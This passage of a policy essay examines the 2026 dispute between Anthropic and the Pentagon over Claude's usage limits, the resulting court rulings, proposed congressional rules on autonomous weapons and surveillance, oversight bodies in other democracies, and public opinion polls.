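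In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Hegseth's January 2026 strategy then extended this demand to all the Pentagon's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two. From December to early March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

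Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

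Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

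Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March under two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. On the morning of 4 March, Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here".

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two designations had to be challenged in different places. It challenged the first designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders, before Lin in San Francisco, and the second before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin (2026) temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March but made clear that the department did not have to use Claude. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained"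 financial risk to one company against the danger of a court managing the department's AI supply during a war.

### Two rulings on two laws

In her final ruling of 27 August 2026, Lin decided for Anthropic on most of its claims. Congress passed what is now § 3252 in 2010 because it was worried about attacks on military computer systems. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Before excluding a supplier, the defence secretary must determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

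Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the definition and that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated three days after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model.

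The department still argued that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised it. Michael's memorandum says the risk grew when Anthropic began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and the Fifth by denying it a fair chance to respond beforehand. MeriTalk reported that she permanently blocked the designation but left the department free to choose another vendor by lawful means.

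On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Section 4713, from a 2018 law, defines supply chain risk more broadly. Its definition refers to "any person" rather than an adversary, and it covers someone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product as well as someone who might sabotage it.

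That wording made Anthropic's motives much less important. According to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic says it builds restrictions into Claude. The judges thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would add more, and so stop Claude from doing work the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

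The majority knew that the government had dropped its claim about manipulating Claude after deployment. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the judges found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. They also cited past refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

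The two courts differed in how they treated an incident in which an Anthropic executive asked a software contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* quotes the D.C. Circuit's opinion that the query caused "alarm" and raised "material doubts" about whether the software might stop working. Lin noted that Michael had not identified anything Anthropic did to stop the operation, and that Amodei had told the department the company had no objection.

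In her dissent, Henderson thought the majority had misread the 2018 law, writing that it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Her reading distinguishes sabotage from open disagreement about terms. The majority's reading is hard to limit to Anthropic, since every developer trains its models and can offer new versions. The best defence of the majority is probably that Anthropic had announced which lawful uses it opposed, so the department had more reason to expect restrictions from it than from a company that had accepted any lawful use.

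The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law. As a result, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their defence work, but cannot enforce the wider bans that Lin struck down.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its ruling, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials, including the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, supported the request and wrote that no other court can revisit the question (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal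 questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Both rulings leave the Pentagon free to buy from another company. They differ on what penalties, beyond a lost contract, the government can impose on a company for refusing. Neither settles whether developers *should* set limits.

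### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It published extracts from the agreement, so its terms can be partly compared with Anthropic's.

OpenAI allows the department to use its models for all lawful purposes, a permission Anthropic had refused. Its clause on weapons bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Anthropic's limit had no such condition. The condition matters because Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, and the department can rewrite the directive. If the department relaxed its policy, OpenAI's clause might permit a weapon that Anthropic's limit would still rule out.

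On surveillance, the first published version relied mainly on existing law, such as the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which would have left the purchased-data gap open. Within days, after public criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording that bars the intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and specifically mentions personal data that the department acquires commercially. This wording is more explicit about purchased data than a ban on "mass" surveillance, which would also be open to dispute over how many people must be affected. However, the word "intentional" could still allow an agency to collect information about Americans while looking for something else.

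The companies also planned to enforce their terms in different ways. Anthropic had firm prohibitions but no technical control over Claude Gov once it had handed the model over. OpenAI accepted softer prohibitions but said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters and keep staff with security clearances involved. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called this safety layer "safety theater". If the filters work, though, they give OpenAI more ability to interrupt a military task than Anthropic had. The possibility of such an interruption was the D.C. Circuit majority's main worry about Anthropic.

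Less is publicly known about other developers' terms. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Developers that have signed with the department since his January strategy have presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause in some form.

### The democratic objection

Hegseth stated the main objection when he announced the designation, writing that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Someone who thinks the designation was unlawful can still take this objection seriously.

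Nobody elected Amodei, the public cannot remove him, and his company's staff do not resemble the public. Lazar's point that a narrow section of society designs AI also applies to the people who write its rules. Lawfare notes that the documents setting out AI models' values are written mostly by the companies' employees, with some outside consultation. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document it calls Claude's constitution, and can rewrite it the next day. In Pitkin's terms, a developer that sets its own limits provides neither formalistic nor descriptive representation. Supporters can claim only that the limits serve the public's interests, and the developer decides whether they do.

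Even if nine in ten Americans agreed with both of Anthropic's limits, they would have no way to keep those limits if the company changed its mind. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions in private negotiations, and the public had no say in which ones it kept. The same freedom would also protect a limit that most people hated. For example, the owner of another AI company might forbid the military from using its model to defend a particular ally, perhaps because of investments in the country threatening that ally. Anyone who defends Anthropic's right to refuse on principle has to accept that owner's right as well, or explain why the right covers only good limits.

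A limit also gives a company more power if the company can grant exceptions to it, because the company then has to judge individual cases, possibly in the middle of an operation. Michael said in court papers that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in the chain of command. The offer was presumably meant to make the limits more flexible, but it would have left a private company to decide an urgent military request. Officials and the company could avoid this by agreeing on exceptions beforehand or by having none.

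In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier selling the military a critical system and then reserving control over lawful uses of it. The distinction is reasonable, but it fits Anthropic imperfectly because the company kept contractual limits but no technical control over models in use.

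### Refusing to sell when there are few suppliers

Supporters of developers' limits reply that a company doesn't govern by refusing to sell, because the government keeps every legal power it had before. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, and Hegseth said that there were plenty. If both men meant what they said, Anthropic had no veto and could only make the department use another vendor.

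This reply weakens the argument that a company's limits protect people. If another company will build the ranking tool, the 100,000 residents will get their scores anyway, and Anthropic's refusal only keeps Anthropic from taking part. A refusal can still draw attention to a practice, as this one did, or delay it while the government changes supplier. But a company's limits achieve less the more easily the government can replace that company.

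A developer's limit protects people roughly to the extent that it obstructs the government, so its supporters cannot claim that it is both effective and harmless to democratic control. If one of ten comparable suppliers refuses, the government has nine left and the refusal is a normal business decision. If the only supplier refuses, its decision determines what the state can do. Residents then have real protection, and Hegseth's complaint about a veto becomes accurate. The same happens if three suppliers remain and all adopt the same limit, even if they never discuss it.

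The real market in early 2026 was somewhere in between. OpenAI was willing to sign, but Claude had been the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, and replacing it was slow enough that Trump allowed six months for it. By April 2026 Anthropic was still talking to senior White House officials, now about its new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. This suggests that other suppliers were not perfect substitutes.

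A shortage of suppliers also makes a company's freedom to refuse less secure. A government that depends on one supplier has the strongest reason to compel it, and Hegseth threatened to do so under the Defense Production Act. A company compelled to sell could no longer defend itself by arguing that refusing to sell is not ruling.

Blacklisting might reduce the number of suppliers that set limits, even if the total number of suppliers stays the same. The 17 former officials argue in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation. Castro had warned in February, before the designation, that some companies might leave the federal market and others might weaken their safeguards to stay in it. The government would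 then have several suppliers on the same terms, and a company that wanted to keep its limits while the law caught up would have to give up defence customers.

Castro wants Congress to set the boundaries, rather than leaving them to corporate policy or executive discretion. He argues that people will treat a safeguard as negotiable if contract pressure can remove it.

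## The view that legislatures and independent overseers should write the rules

Castro's proposal that Congress set the boundaries reflects a common view of how a democracy should control its security services. Elected legislators write the limits into law, and bodies independent of the agencies check that the agencies follow them. This prevents a president or a supplier from changing the limits alone.

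### The case for a legislature

A president comes from one party, and people who voted for somebody else may have nobody to speak for them in the cabinet, whereas a legislature also includes members from the losing parties. In the surveillance example, half of the 2,000 mistaken flags fell on a minority of 10,000 people. A president can win without any of that minority's votes, but a member of Congress whose district includes its neighbourhoods has a strong reason to ask why so many constituents are under investigation. Another member may represent the city that the last attacker struck. Both members have to find a text that enough of their colleagues will support, and each has to vote on the record.

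Statutes are also harder to reverse. Biden's 2024 framework lasted about 19 months because his successor could end it with a signature. To repeal a statute, a president needs a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate.

Supporters of this view can accept most of the argument from civilian control, including that voters should choose who commands the armed forces. But they point out that the US Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for those forces. The White House's description of the chain of command omits that power.

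In practice, the Senate Armed Services Committee traditionally writes its annual defence bill in closed sessions, and committee staff negotiate the final version in private. But the committee's work on AI in 2026 was bipartisan. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Republican majority accepted language that largely tracks a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. In *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), Coons's office said the bill followed the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist AI companies for insisting on safeguards.

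### What the Senate committee approved

The committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, Congress's main annual defence policy bill, on 10 June 2026, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11.

The draft keeps the Pentagon's undefined phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), this responsibility is defined to mean that a commander or operator can supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force, can ensure that it complies with US and international law, and understands the operational context. The committee's definition is fairly close to meaningful human control because it includes understanding the situation and being able to stop the weapon,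 though it does not expressly require anyone to foresee what the weapon will do.

Systems would also need fail-safe mechanisms for switching to manual control. They would have to give operators adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. If an officer approves a strike on a building that turns out to be a school, the record should show which images and signals the system relied on and why it proposed that building. Without that record, investigators may have little evidence beyond the officer's memory.

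The committee would turn the senior review in Directive 3000.09 into law and add testing criteria. Reviewers would sort systems into two tiers of risk, with a required level of human judgment for each. Operators would train to question, override or disengage a system. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would have to check that weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

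An incident repository would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are worth recording because when an operator rejects a wrong target at the last moment, there are no casualties and so probably no inquiry, even if the software will make the same mistake again.

The draft bans using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Congress had already made human judgment over nuclear use US policy in its fiscal 2025 defence law, according to Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. The committee would replace that statement of policy with a prohibition. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well, so a president deciding alone whether to launch might still be choosing among targets that an AI system had selected.

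The draft would bar the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association found these protections less specific than those in other Democrats' bills. In its *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), Coons's office had summarised the bill behind the draft as a ban on "mass surveillance", which leaves room for the same argument that Anthropic's limit did over how many people must be monitored before surveillance counts as "mass".

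The draft also supports military AI, urging the department to "maximize uses" of it. These provisions govern only the Pentagon, so the domestic security agency with the ranking tool could keep using it.

### Three rival bills

Other Democratic senators had introduced their own bills. Adam Schiff's is the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026). Elissa Slotkin's is the AI Guardrails Act, which her office outlines in the *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). Mark Kelly worked with Representative Suhas Subramanyam on the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), and the committee included substantial portions of it in the draft.

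| | Committee draft | Schiff | Slotkin | Kelly–Subramanyam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of force | "Ultimate human responsibility" | A designated commander answers for every engagement | No autonomous lethal force without appropriate human judgment | "Ultimate human responsibility" |
| Surveillance in the US | Banned in general terms | Banned in detail, including the purchase of personal data | Banned in general terms | Not covered |
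| AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Banned | Banned | Banned | Not covered |
| Main way out | No waiver of the three bans | Long list of exempt systems | Defence secretary can waive the ban on autonomous force | Duties apply "when appropriate given system design" |

Schiff's bill, the most ambitious, would tie the Pentagon's AI weapons to the five ethical principles of 2020 as they stood on 1 January 2025, so Hegseth could not use a speech to discard the principle on unintended bias. The department would have to publish any revision of the principles 30 days before it took effect.

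Schiff's proposal would also bar the Pentagon from buying Americans' personal data from brokers, and from using AI to track anyone's location in the United States without a warrant or similar authority. The ban covers uses with a forbidden "intent, purpose, or outcome", which makes it much stronger than OpenAI's contract, which bars only *intentional* surveillance. Any agency that received the Pentagon's data or tools would have to obey the same rules.

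The bill's exceptions undo much of this. One section exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from several parts of the bill, including the part with the surveillance bans. Software that profiles residents is not a weapon, so if it runs with little human input, a Pentagon lawyer could argue that it is a semi-autonomous system exempt from the bans. The same section exempts unarmed platforms, which seem to include surveillance drones. Schiff presumably didn't intend this, since the bans would then fail to cover much of what they describe. The bill also contains two cross-references to paragraphs that do not exist. Drafters can fix these problems, but they show how easily poor wording can weaken a limit.

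His accountability provision has a different problem, because it requires the designated commander, the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system, to exercise ultimate judgment and control over the use of force. Just Security reports that US forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign in Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. A general who accepts responsibility for strikes at that pace still cannot judge each one.

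Slotkin's bill consists almost entirely of three prohibitions. The defence secretary could waive the one on autonomous lethal force in extraordinary circumstances if the system's error rate was no higher than a human operator's. The committee adopted the prohibitions without the waiver. An error rate is a poor test here because it counts different kinds of mistake equally. A weapon that misses fewer enemy vehicles than a soldier would, but hits more buses, can have the same error rate.

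Kelly and Subramanyam have the best proposal for who should review autonomous weapons. The director of operational test and evaluation would have to certify an unsupervised autonomous weapon before anyone fielded it, and would publish the testing standards. Under Directive 3000.09, the reviewers are senior officials who may want the weapon. But the proposal requires weapons to allow supervision and intervention only "when appropriate given system design," a phrase it uses four times. An engineer who designs a missile without a radio link could say that supervision is not appropriate for that design.

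### Blocked in the Senate

The committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9. On 14 July a motion to begin debate in the full Senate won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, and the Senate has not returned to the bill since. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives these figures and reported on 17 November that staff from the two armed services committees were still negotiating a compromise. Both bills expire if Congress does not pass a compromise by 3 January 2027.

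The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, which would write the rules itself on topics listed by Congress. Just Security describes a provision from Representative Sara Jacobs that would order the department to update Directive 3000.09 and extend it to software that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions to use force. That would include tools that recommend targets, some of which are not now subject to the directive's senior review. Jacobs also joined Democrat Don Beyer and Republican Tom Barrett in a separate bill on human control of lethal strikes, which her office announced in July 2026.

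The AI provisions now depend on disputes over other issues. *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), a legal briefing, ranks the total level of defence spending as the most contentious issue, closely followed by possible renewed military action against Iran. Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Senate committee, expects the defence bill and the spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", Defense Daily reported. A legislator who supports the rules on autonomous weapons may still vote against the package because of these other disputes.

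Democrats won both chambers in the November election. If the bill expires, the Senate committee will have to start again, probably with Reed as chair. He co-wrote the separate bill that the committee's AI language came from. This improves the prospects for stricter rules, but Trump would still have to sign them unless Congress overrode his veto. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, and by 12 November Democrats and their allies had won at least 255 House seats and 55 Senate seats.

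### What independent overseers add

Legislators have little time for any one agency, and their interest rises and falls with the news. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from political science between "police patrols", in which overseers look for trouble, and "fire alarms", in which they wait for somebody to complain. Legislators tend to prefer alarms because patrols take more resources. Alarms work badly for secret programmes. The 2,000 people whom the ranking tool wrongly flagged, for example, do not know that they have anything to complain about. Independent bodies can patrol full time. Britain, Canada and the Netherlands have each designed theirs differently.

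Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a serving or retired senior judge whom the prime minister appoints on the recommendation of the justice minister and the heads of the judiciary. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister who authorises interception, hacking or the use of a bulk dataset generally needs approval from the commissioner or a fellow judge before the warrant takes effect. In urgent cases, the judge reviews the warrant afterwards and can cancel it. Officials must give the judges the documents they need. A British agency would probably need such a warrant to hold and examine the records behind the ranking tool. The judge would ask whether doing so was necessary and proportionate. This is close to asking whether finding 30 more threats justifies investigating 1,800 more innocent people, though the law doesn't set a numerical threshold.

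Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency can review any federal body's national security work after the event and see almost everything except cabinet secrets. The cabinet appoints its members on the prime minister's recommendation, after consultation with other party leaders. The agency can report findings and recommend changes, but it cannot stop an operation. In an early review, it warned that the country's intelligence service might have breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable search by using location data without a warrant. The review was about data rather than AI, but it concerned the kind of gap that Anthropic complained of in US law.

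The Netherlands divides oversight of its intelligence services between two bodies. A small board, mostly former judges, must approve the most intrusive powers before the services use them, and its refusal is binding. A separate review committee has direct access to the services' systems and investigates what they have done. The lower house of parliament puts forward candidates for both. Under a temporary law in force since 2024, the review committee can also halt some operations while they are running. In 2022 the committee examined automated tools that search huge collections of open and leaked data, and concluded that existing law did not provide enough safeguards for such powerful tools.

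Prior approval and later review catch different faults. A judge can refuse a warrant application before the tool is used, but must rely on a prediction of what it will do. A reviewer who studies a year of results could discover that the tool flagged innocent members of a minority far more often than other innocent people, though by then investigators would already have opened the files of the people it flagged.

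The nearest US equivalent for surveillance is much weaker. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats, which the president fills with the Senate's consent, and no more than three members may come from one party. It can review and advise on counterterrorism programmes but cannot stop them. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member and no quorum. A statute that guarantees a mix of parties on an oversight board is of little use if the president can dismiss one party's members.

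### A proposal to notify legislatures

Malik and colleagues proposed in October 2026 that governments tell legislators about certain autonomous cyber operations as they happen. The proposal covers offensive operations that might affect civilian infrastructure and in which a system can attack without a person approving each engagement. It excludes purely defensive tools.

Within 72 hours of authorising such a deployment, the government would notify a legislative committee with legal access to secrets. The notice would confirm that officials had established who was deploying and commanding the system and had assessed proportionality. It would also identify the targets and the foreseeable side effects, but leave out the classified evidence. Because officials could easily write a notice with little substance behind it, the committee could hold a closed session to question the people who did the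 internal review. It would then publish a redacted finding. The team reasons that officials would struggle to keep a false story consistent through several rounds of questions, but they know of no direct test of this idea in secret oversight.

The more important part of the paper compares oversight committees in six democracies. All but India's defence committee have some legal right to classified material. Yet at most one of the six could lawfully receive the proposed notice today, because the statutes that give committees access to secrets often also restrict their access to information about particular operations. Australia's committee may not review any particular operation, past, current or planned. The British committee may review one only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is not part of anything ongoing, so the head of the government under scrutiny has a veto. French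 law bars the committee from receiving information about current operations or the instructions that authorised them. Germany's committee oversees the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units.

The two US congressional intelligence committees are the exception, but only for covert action under intelligence law. Another statute covers the military's own cyber operations and requires a quarterly briefing to different committees. By contrast, the defence secretary must notify Congress in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, such as a raid to kill or capture a named person. Malik and colleagues suggest amending the cyber statute to require notice of each autonomous deployment.

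The scores are based on the team's own reading of the statutes. As a check, the team had three instances of a language model score the same bodies separately. Their scores exactly matched the team's on only 53% of the entries, but all three rated one body in six as clearly able to receive the notice.

Elsewhere the team would copy Canada's rule for its committee of parliamentarians, a separate body from its review agency. A minister can stop the committee from reviewing an ongoing activity if the review would cause harm, but must give reasons and allow the review once the activity ends. The team would add a duty to notify when an activity is authorised. They concede that a government could avoid this duty by never making the internal finding that triggers it, so they want lawmakers to attach the duty to the authorisation itself.

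The British judges and the Dutch approval board see some operations before they begin, so independent overseers are not entirely excluded from current activity. But the judges are unelected, and the law most often excludes the elected members who might speak for the people affected. The proposal would narrow that gap without giving legislators control, because an autonomous cyberattack can be over in minutes and a committee that hears of it on the third day can only ask questions.

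### Slow, vague and hard to enforce

Critics can argue that technology changes faster than legislatures can pass laws. In 2023, members of both parties proposed a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons. Few limits on military AI are less controversial, yet three years later the ban was still in a stalled bill. In that time, the Pentagon changed its whole approach to responsible AI.

The defence bill gives Congress a chance to legislate every year, which partly answers the objection that it is too slow. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the fiscal 2026 law required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard framework for assessing the models it uses. Congress has found it easier to require committees and frameworks than to pass prohibitions, which counts somewhat against the view that it should write the rules. However, the Senate minority's power to block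 bills, which slows Congress down, also makes its laws durable because a minority can block their repeal.

Vague wording is harder to excuse, because a statute that uses the word "appropriate" lets the executive decide what is appropriate, much as the directive does. The Coons–Reed bill would also require human oversight and manual override only "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), so whoever sets the threshold decides when the requirement ends. Supporters can answer that no statute can anticipate every weapon, and that loose language probably helped win Republican votes. The draft's more concrete duties, such as keeping records of target selection, would also give investigators something to check even if nobody agrees on what "appropriate" means.

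That assumes somebody outside the Pentagon can check compliance. Under Schiff's bill, the defence secretary would have to stop using any system that he cannot certify as compliant, but he would do the certifying himself. He would also have to justify "continued use" of the same systems until he fixes them, which weakens the order to stop. The Coons–Reed bill would exempt some weapons that the secretary considers safer and more reliable than the alternatives, if Congress is notified and does not object. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress cannot block an executive decision without passing a law, so an objection alone might have no legal force.

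Courts may not help much either. A person who was wrongly bombed abroad, or who never learned of a secret score, is unlikely to get a hearing. Congress therefore relies mostly on political pressure. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds that the Senate bill contains many reporting requirements and limits on officials' travel that last until they do what Congress asked. Restricting travel is an unusual way to enforce weapons law, and Congress would probably not use it if officials reliably complied.

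Congress has stronger tools, including the power to refuse to pay for a weapon that lacks the required certificate. Spending without its approval is illegal. It can also hold hearings and demand documents, though a minority party cannot do either on its own. Adam Smith, the Democrat in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has promised more public testimony from senior officials and a revived oversight subcommittee, and his oversight topics include contracts with private companies (Greenberg Traurig). A determined administration can still delay its answers, classify them or go to court, and that Congress would end after two years.

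Defenders of legislation can fairly reply that an executive willing to ignore a statute would ignore its own directives even more readily, and has already shown it will punish a company for its contract terms. If the executive breaks a statute, officials who object at least have a legal reason to refuse, and the next administration has grounds to investigate. But this reply supports statutes only as the least weak of the available limits on an unwilling president. It also depends on legislators wanting to enforce the rules they wrote, which they may not if the president belongs to their party or the people on the list are unpopular with their voters.

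## The view that the public should be asked directly

Advocates of public participation would rather ask citizens about national security AI than leave officials and legislators to guess their views from election results, which are a poor guide to opinion on any single issue. Yes-or-no opinions on 20 issues can combine in more than a million ways, but most US elections offer only two serious candidates. Party choice has also been a poor guide to views on AI so far. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an October 2026 survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but few thought either main party had an advantage in handling AI. A month later voters gave Democrats both chambers of Congress. Officials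 cannot tell from that result how many false alarms voters would accept to find one more attacker, or whether they want weapons that choose their own targets.

Asking people directly is compatible with elections. The defence secretary could still make the decision, but would know what the public thought about that particular question. Hegseth invoked the American people in arguing against Anthropic, and a survey is one way to find out what they want.

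### Three polls during the Anthropic dispute

Three organisations polled Americans during the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and each had some interest in the results. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank where Castro works, commissioned the polling firm Morning Consult to survey 1,976 adults, and Castro used the results to argue again for limits set by law.

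Morning Consult also surveyed 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March for the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), sponsored by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants safeguards on military AI. The group announced the results in *New Poll* (Rocco, 2026), which mentions that its president and its head of policy had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

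The polling firm Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters online from 8 to 12 March for *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). The firm names no outside client, but it used the results to promote its own data service.

The two Morning Consult polls found similar support for human control over lethal force. ITIF found that 79% of adults want a human always to make the final decision, including 81% of both Republicans and Democrats. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked two nearly identical questions about requiring a human operator's approval before an AI system can kill, and 73% were in favour each time. Its best-known figure is that 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment and not be "left entirely" to AI, but this is less informative because even the Pentagon could accept that statement.

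Opinion on surveillance is less settled. In the advocacy group's poll, 62% said the government should not be allowed to use AI to continuously track Americans' communications and movements, and 24% said it should. ITIF found that 70% think AI monitoring of Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment, but only 46% said the government should use AI surveillance solely on specific targets and with a warrant. The rest may include people who wanted a complete ban, so this result is not evidence that most people would accept surveillance without a warrant.

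### How wording changes the answers

Two of the polls asked what should happen when a company refuses to let the government use its AI for certain purposes, but they offered different answer choices.

| Answer | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Change Research |
|---|---|---|
| The company decides | Not offered | 42% |
| The two sides negotiate or compromise | 41% | 23% |
| The government or military gets the use it wants | 12% | 17% |
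| The government bans the company from doing business in the US | 16% | Not offered |
| Not sure or something else | 31% | 18% |

The advocacy group's poll left out the most popular answer in the other poll, that the government should accept the refusal and buy elsewhere, although both Amodei and Hegseth had described that as possible. This may partly explain why 31% were unsure, compared with 12% to 17% on the group's other questions. The polls also differed in whom they covered and what they described. One covered all adults and named the two disputed uses, while the other covered registered voters and referred only to "certain purposes".

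The same group also asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life. The possible answers ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", which don't fit a yes-or-no question. Although 29% agreed, only 13% opposed requiring an operator's approval, so at least 16% of the sample said that AI weapons should be allowed to kill without a human decision but did not oppose requiring one. The answer scale probably confused some of them.

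Support can also shrink as a question becomes more specific. ITIF found that 67% of adults think technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on the use of their products, even when the government disagrees. But only 53% said companies should have the right to restrict their AI from uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Republican support fell from 65% to 43%. Although ITIF calls Democratic support "largely steady", it fell from 73% to 58%. The second question was also about a right rather than a responsibility, so it's unclear how much of the fall came from the examples.

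Naming people in a poll question brings in party loyalty. When Change Research described the dispute as one between Anthropic and Hegseth, 47% of voters sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth. Democrats favoured the company by 78% to 4%, while Republicans favoured Hegseth by 62% to 14%. The Republicans who favoured him may have been judging the contract terms or backing their own party's defence secretary.

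The clearest contrast between abstract and concrete questions comes from Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), for which 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers in March and April. One question, on the use of AI in war, began with a description of Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response, and most of the comments were hostile. Another included the US military's statement that AI had helped it identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours, at a pace that would otherwise have been impossible. A plurality expressed support in response to that question.

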